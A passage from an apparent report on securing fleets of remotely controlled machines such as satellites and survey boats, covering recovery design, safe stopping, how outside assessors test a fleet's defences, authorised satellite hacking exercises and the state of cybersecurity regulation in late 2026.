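| Automatic return to the old version | Faulty new version | Crash on purpose to bring back an old flaw | Lowest permitted version number |
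| Safe mode | Failed sensor or low power | Trigger it if it has weaker checks | The same checks in every mode |
| Health reports | Worn or broken parts | Report that all is well | Attestation and a second sensor |

An ordinary restart timer, or watchdog, restarts the computer if the main program fails to send it a signal every few seconds, but malicious code can keep sending the signal. A stronger watchdog runs on the small safety computer and requires a signed message from land, perhaps once a week, which the control computer can pass on but can't forge. If the company suspects an infection, it stops signing messages. Within a week, the safety computer cuts the power to the control computer and restarts it from the recovery copy.

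That copy could be the boat's rescue program. It must be stored in memory with a physical write lock that only the safety computer controls, or malicious code can erase it before it is used. The company should replace the copy from time to time, in harbour, because an attacker could easily use a five-year-old flaw in it to get back in.

The signed timer lets an attacker force a boat into recovery by jamming its link for a week. A long storm or a fault at the satellite provider could do the same. This is acceptable if recovery interrupts only the survey and the rescue program still checks every tag and signature. Otherwise, recovery would have the same weakness as a satellite's automatic clear mode. *SpyChain* lists unauthorised access during safe mode among the known attack techniques that match its own scenario.

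Cleaning the control computer may also not be enough. If malicious code has spread to the sonar, it can return as soon as the control computer restarts. The safety computer should cut the power to every other device, start the control computer alone, and then bring the devices back one at a time, checking the firmware of each. On a satellite this may be impossible, because the infected part could be the radio that carries the repair. A second radio with its own software and keys would solve this, but many small satellites don't have the space or power for one.

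### When stopping is dangerous

Many machines aren't safe when they stop, so an emergency stop can be the wrong response to an infection. A drone falls, and a car that loses power in the fast lane puts its passengers in danger, as the Wrangler's owners found. A satellite that shuts down completely may lose its battery heaters and never restart. Satellite engineers therefore designed safe mode to keep essential systems running. The satellite typically turns its solar panels towards the sun, switches off its instruments and waits for commands.

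A survey boat that stops its engine in a current of 1 knot drifts 24 nautical miles in a day, possibly into a shipping lane or on to rocks. The right response depends on where it is:

| Situation | Safer response |
|---|---|
| Harbour, with people nearby | Stop the engine and tie up |
| Open sea, no ships near | Hold position at low speed |
| Shipping lane | Leave slowly by a stored route, with lights and AIS on |
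| Close to rocks | Move to deeper water, then hold position |
| Low battery | Drift, and report the position |

The rescue program has to make this choice without the control program or the obstacle model, since either could be infected. It needs a stored chart, a compass, a GPS receiver and a simple radar alarm. It will steer less well than the full system, so the company should test it in traffic before relying on it.

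The company also has to decide who may order a stop. If one employee can halt all 200 boats with one message, an intruder in the control room can do the same, but an order that needs three signatures may come too late. A reasonable compromise is to let one person stop a single boat immediately and to require a second person's key to stop more than ten boats in an hour. When the whole fleet runs the same suspect software version, ordering every boat to slow down may be better than stopping them all, because it gives staff time to find out which boats are infected.

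## Judging whether a fleet is adequately protected

A fleet's design documents can specify signed updates, separate keys and locked recovery copies, but the fleet may still be open to attack because somebody left a check switched off, as at the Polish wind and solar farms. Outside assessors, such as buyers, insurers and regulators, therefore need to find out what the machines actually do. They often have only a few days and can't read the source code, so they need to choose carefully what to ask for first and which answers to accept.

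### What to ask for, in order

The assessor should start with the map of routes, because every later answer covers only the connections the company knows about. The assessor should examine who controls the signing keys before examining signature checks, because a working check gives little protection if the wrong people can sign.

| Ask for | Evidence | Only an assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Map of routes | A list of connections that matches a boat the assessor inspects | "Only our staff can reach the boats." |
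| Key custody | A record of every signature that matches the list of releases | "Our keys are in secure hardware." |
| Signature checks | A boat that rejects an altered file while the assessor watches | "Our boats support signed updates." |
| Recovery drills | Dated records of drills at sea, including the failures | "The boats recover automatically." |

The assessor can test the map by picking a boat in harbour and tracing its cables and antennas with an engineer. Even a harmless connection missing from the map, such as a maker's own SIM card, is a bad sign, because whoever missed it may have missed others. The map should also cover the control room. In November 2026 CYSAT reported that the ground software for F Prime, NASA's open-source framework for spacecraft programs, still had no login. Anyone who reaches a computer running software like that may be able to send commands.

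To judge key custody, the assessor needs to know who can sign, how many people a release requires, and how the company would cancel a stolen key. Secure hardware helps only partly, because an intruder may still get files signed, as happened at Red Hat. The keys on the machines matter too, since CYSAT also reported four flaws in iDirect satellite terminals that leak the network's keys.

A test of signature checks needs at least three files: the current genuine one, a copy with a harmless alteration, and an old genuine one. The boat should accept the first and reject the other two. Without the current genuine file, a boat whose broken installer rejects everything would pass the test.

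Testing a few boats can easily miss a problem that affects only part of the fleet. Suppose the check is off on 10 of the 200 boats. A random sample of 20 boats would miss all ten about a third of the time, and the assessor would have to test 51 boats for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing two or three boats with real files and reading the setting from all 200 takes less work. Remote attestation can make that reading trustworthy if the designers included the setting in what the security chip records at start-up.

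In a recovery drill, the assessor should choose the boat and the day, and the boat should be recovered without anyone touching it. Ten successes in ten drills are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 test images. A failure rate that high could leave 52 boats adrift in a fleet-wide attack.

All this evidence goes out of date. The company should record the machine, the software version and the date with each test result, and repeat the test after any repair that could have reset the machine to its factory settings.

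### What an authorised attack adds

The four requests mostly check defences that somebody has thought of. In an authorised attack, the owner invites testers to break in, and they may find a weakness that nobody thought to ask about. If they get in, the owner knows that someone else with the same access could too.

A failed attack is harder to interpret. Suppose the assessor initially puts the chance of a serious flaw at 50%. A team with the design documents, a copy of the machine and six weeks might find such a flaw 80% of the time. If that team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 17%. A team with one day and no documents might find it 10% of the time, so its failure would lower the chance only to 47%. These figures are guesses, but they are a good reason to read about the testers' access and time before reading their result.

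#### OPS-SAT

In 2023 the European Space Agency let a team from the French company Thales attack OPS-SAT, a small satellite that outsiders could use to test software too risky for normal missions. OPS-SAT was also one of the three satellites studied in *Space Odyssey*.

According to ESA (2023), the testers had inside information about the satellite, an identical copy on the ground to practise on, and the same permission to upload software as other experimenters. They uploaded a program that looked harmless but introduced a weakness, and later used that weakness to reach the control layer, which is normally closed to experimenters. They then replaced a picture from the satellite's camera and turned the satellite away from its intended direction. Thales (2023) adds that its four researchers could mask chosen areas in the images and hide their activity from ESA.

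Thales announced that it had seized control of the satellite, while ESA said it had kept control throughout. Both statements can be true if the testers controlled the camera and the satellite's orientation for a while and ESA could take back control at any time. But ESA knew in advance what would happen, so the exercise was a poor test of whether its staff would have noticed a real attack.

The result shows that a hostile guest program could take over OPS-SAT. That matters to any operator who runs customers' software, although ESA says that none of its other satellites lets outside teams run their own software, and that it has since closed the route Thales used. The result doesn't show that a stranger could have got in by radio, because the testers were allowed to upload their program. For the same reason, a failed attack would have been no evidence about the security of the command link,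 though it would have been fairly good evidence that OPS-SAT could confine guest programs.

The recovery was also easier than it might have been, because the whole demonstration took place in working memory, which ESA then reset.

#### Moonlighter

Hack-A-Sat is a hacking contest sponsored by the US Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The August 2023 final was the first to use a satellite in orbit. Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force’s first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023) describes how five teams faced nine challenges, seven of which took place on the satellite Moonlighter. In one challenge, teams had to make the satellite photograph a target they chose and send the picture down. In another, they had to bypass a restriction on photographing certain places. The Italian team mHACKeroni won $50,000.

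The organisers limited what could go wrong. Moonlighter had no propulsion, according to AFRL's *Hack-A-Sat’s Moonlighter satellite deploys to low earth orbit*, so nobody could move it into another orbit. Kratos reports that the organisers operated the satellite themselves and that the teams had to share a handful of contact windows. A week before the contest, nobody knew when those windows would be.

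A team's failure would have proved almost nothing about Moonlighter's security, since the team might have run out of time. A success is not much evidence about other satellites either, because Moonlighter's builders designed it to be hacked. The contest was more useful as training and as a reminder of how much short passes slow down even an invited attacker.

Europe held a similar contest in November 2025. Jenkins (2025), in *Europe hosts first in-orbit satellite cybersecurity competition*, reports that five teams worked on an orbiting D-Orbit spacecraft. In some challenges, they had to break into a simulated ground station and get from there to the satellite's software. This is closer to the most likely real route than an attack that starts on board. ESA's head of system security told The Journal of Space Commerce, for *CTRL+Space CTF*, that the event proved satellites can be protected "even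 for the most challenging security scenarios". That claim seems too strong, because a contest only shows how players did on the problems its organisers set, and real attackers can choose others.

#### CyberCUBE

ESA's test satellite CyberCUBE went into orbit on 7 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Romania leads its first private ESA mission with CyberCUBE launch*. According to ESA's *CyberCUBE* (2026), outside experimenters can run their own programs on an experimental unit and reprogram part of its hardware, after testing everything on a ground copy. The unit monitors its own processor, memory and data lines for unusual behaviour. Experiments could start about a month after launch at the earliest. ESA's document dates from May and describes facilities, so it is not evidence that any of these defences works.

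ESA's description of a satellite that runs experiments shows how an assessor can read a list of security features. ESA says that experiments have their own radio link, which physically separates the experimental unit from the rest of the satellite. But the unit still exchanges data with the main computer, and an attacker would look for a way across that connection. If ESA let a capable team try this and the team failed, that would be good evidence for the separation. An ordinary experiment that causes no trouble is not good evidence, because it wasn't designed to cross that connection.

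The same document lists RSA with 1,024-bit keys among the available functions, although NIST has not allowed keys of that length for making signatures since the end of 2013. That may not matter, because the satellite's updates carry XMSS signatures, which rely on hash functions instead. However, each XMSS key consists of many parts, and the signer may use each part only once, because reusing one can let an attacker forge signatures. The assessor should therefore ask what each function protects, and how the signing computer tracks which parts it has used after it is restored from a backup.

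### What the rules require

An assessor may hope that a certificate will answer some of these questions. In late 2026 that depends heavily on the type of machine.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | In force for all new EU road vehicles since July 2024 | Vehicle makers |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026, most others from December 2027 | Makers of connected products |
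| EU Space Act | Proposal | Nobody yet |
| IEEE 3536-2026, for satellites | Voluntary standard | Only those who agree to it by contract |
| US Satellite Cybersecurity Act | Bill | Nobody yet |
| US connected vehicle rule | In force, with a software ban from model year 2027 | Makers and importers of passenger cars |

#### Road vehicles

Road vehicles have the most developed rules. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to manage cyber risks from design until the cars are off the road, and an approval authority checks both the maker's system for doing this and each type of vehicle. Regulation 156 requires the maker to protect the authenticity of software updates. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to its old software or a safe state.

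Both regulations rely on the maker to protect the vehicle, but neither stops the maker from using its own access. A bus like the one Ruter tested could comply with both, and its maker could still switch it off from abroad. A bus fleet's operator has to restrict that access by contract or block the connection.

The US rule issued in January 2025 bans certain communication hardware and automated-driving software with links to China or Russia, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in them. This addresses the fear that a government could order a maker to misuse its access, but it doesn't address a badly protected update server in a friendly country. The rule also doesn't cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds, including most buses and heavy trucks.

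#### Connected products

The Cyber Resilience Act may help the survey company most, because it covers many of the parts in a boat. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products, and they must also inform affected users. From December 2027, new products must come with secure settings by default. Had that rule applied earlier, Hitachi would probably have had to switch on the signature check in controllers like those at the Polish farms.

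Equipment sold before that date is exempt from most of these duties unless somebody substantially modifies it, so old controllers will stay in use for a long time. Makers generally have to provide security fixes for at least five years, but a survey boat might work for 20, so the buyer should get a written commitment to fixes for the longer period. The Act also excludes several groups of products that have their own rules, including road vehicles, certified aircraft and some marine equipment.

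#### Satellites

Satellites have much less regulation. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, covers larger operators of the ground infrastructure behind space services, but usually not small firms. The European Commission proposed the Space Act in June 2025 to set common rules for safety, resilience and sustainability.

De Selding's *Back to square one* reports that in December 2025 governments asked for a thorough rewrite of the EU Space Act to simplify it and remove seemingly needless costs for builders and operators. Agence Europe's *Member States call for Space Act text to be simplified* reports that Germany, Hungary and Italy were among those that wanted a directive, which each country would turn into its own law, instead of a regulation that applies directly. In May 2026 ministers again found the text unready. De Selding's *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back*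 reports that the open issues were military systems, satellites with both civilian and military uses, and operators from outside the EU.

The proposed EU Space Act has progressed more easily in the European Parliament, whose industry committee backed it by 72 votes to one on 19 November (*MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, The Brussels Times, 2026). But governments rejected a third rewrite in December (*EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act*, SatNews, 2026).

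Cybersecurity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The committee wants to fit the Act's measures into NIS2, and governments had also asked for space cybersecurity to follow NIS2, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. A separate, shorter law on cybersecurity might therefore pass sooner, though nobody appears to have proposed one.

The voluntary standard, IEEE 3536-2026, is the first full design standard for secure satellites from the IEEE, an engineers' association, according to CYSAT. The IEEE approved it in March 2026 but had not published the companion standard on specific controls by November. An operator who claims to follow IEEE 3536-2026 may therefore have a sound design process, but a particular satellite may still accept unsigned updates.

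In the United States, the Satellite Cybersecurity Act has passed committee for a third time. Earlier versions directed CISA to collect voluntary recommendations for satellite operators. If the current bill is similar, it would give operators more advice without requiring them to follow it.

#### Drones and boats

These rules don't cover small drones and boats. Sharifi and colleagues note that drones have no standard benchmarks for resistance to jamming, so a buyer can't easily compare two makers' claims. The classification societies, which set technical standards for ships, have had cybersecurity requirements for new ships since July 2024, but these mostly apply to cargo and passenger ships far larger than a survey boat. The survey company could legally send all 200 boats to sea without any outside check on how they verify orders.

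### Binding rules or voluntary standards

People who want binding rules can point out that voluntary advice has not achieved much. Few developers in the Bochum survey said they used encryption or authentication. According to CYSAT's summary, ENISA's 2026 report rated space highly critical for the first time but found no improvement in the sector's cyber maturity. That is weak evidence against voluntary standards in particular, because it doesn't show how the sector would have done under strict rules.

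Operators are also likely to buy too little protection, because they pay for it but bear only part of the harm from an attack. A hijacked satellite could damage other operators' satellites, and an infected modem could help flood a network that thousands of people use. Competition makes this worse, since a company that pays for proper testing may lose a contract to one that doesn't.

Critics of such rules worry mostly about fixed costs. If compliance cost €200,000 whatever the size of the fleet, the survey company would pay €1,000 per boat, while a university with one small satellite would pay the full amount and might cancel the mission. Delay is another concern, because a satellite that misses its launch while waiting for approval may wait months for another. Outside Europe, the objection is partly about trade. The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback*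 (2026) reports that the US government has formally objected to the Act.

Some of this disagreement is about detail. In Space Intel Report's *11 Months and 2 Revisions Later*, Kokkori, a defender of the draft, accepted many of the industry's comments and agreed that Europe shouldn't over-regulate, but added, "We cannot have the Wild West in space activities." Exempting small firms would reduce the cost, and the Parliament's committee has proposed this for the Act's rules on environmental footprints. It is a worse idea for cybersecurity, because small satellites often use the same few radio modules and an operator's small size doesn't deter attackers.

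A short list of binding minimum requirements seems the best compromise. It could require that machines reject orders and updates that lack valid authentication, that these checks are on when the machine leaves the factory, and that the operator has tested recovery. The requirements should specify the result and leave the method open. For example, a law that named HAWK as the approved signature scheme would have needed changing once Anthropic published its attack.

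*Beyond Obscurity* proposes a similar checklist of minimum security features for small satellites, with a standard test bench. A shared bench would reduce costs, because a module's maker could pay for one test and every university that buys the module could use the result. Each university would still have to show that it had switched those features on.

### A three-day assessment of the survey boats

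Suppose an insurer sends an assessor to the survey company for three days. The assessor inspects a boat and finds that the map of routes is accurate, and the signing records match the releases. The result depends on three other answers.

The company says all 200 of its boats check signatures. The assessor picks boat 63, which is in harbour, and boat 148, which is at sea. The company sends both the current settings file, a copy with one character changed in a comment, and last year's genuine file. Both boats accept the first file, reject the other two and report why. Signed start-up records show that the check is switched on in 199 boats. The remaining boat has a flat battery and isn't transmitting. This is strong evidence because the assessor chose the boats, the test could have disproved the claim, and the records cover nearly the whole fleet.

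The company also says that any boat can recover from malicious code within a week. Its records show one drill, 14 months ago, on a boat tied up in harbour. The rescue program didn't start, so an engineer climbed aboard and pressed the reset button. The company counted the drill as a success because the boat was working again by lunchtime. But nobody will be aboard to press the button at sea, so the drill is mild evidence against the claim. The assessor asks for five drills on boats at sea within 90 days, with a support ship nearby. Five successes would still leave a lot of doubt about the failure rate, but the drills would very probably expose a recovery system that never works without help.

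The third answer comes from the control computer's maker, which can service the computer remotely. The maker says only trained staff can use this access and it records every session. It won't show the records or let anyone test its servers, because other customers use them too. The answer may be true, and the refusal is reasonable, but the assessor can't verify the answer and so shouldn't give the company credit for it.

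The company can rely much less on the maker's answer by blocking the connection and opening it only for agreed repairs. The assessor can test the block by asking the maker to connect to a boat while it is on and confirming that the attempt fails. The insurer then offers cover on condition that the company blocks the maker's access on all boats within a week, which takes only a signed settings file, and accepts a price review after the fifth drill.
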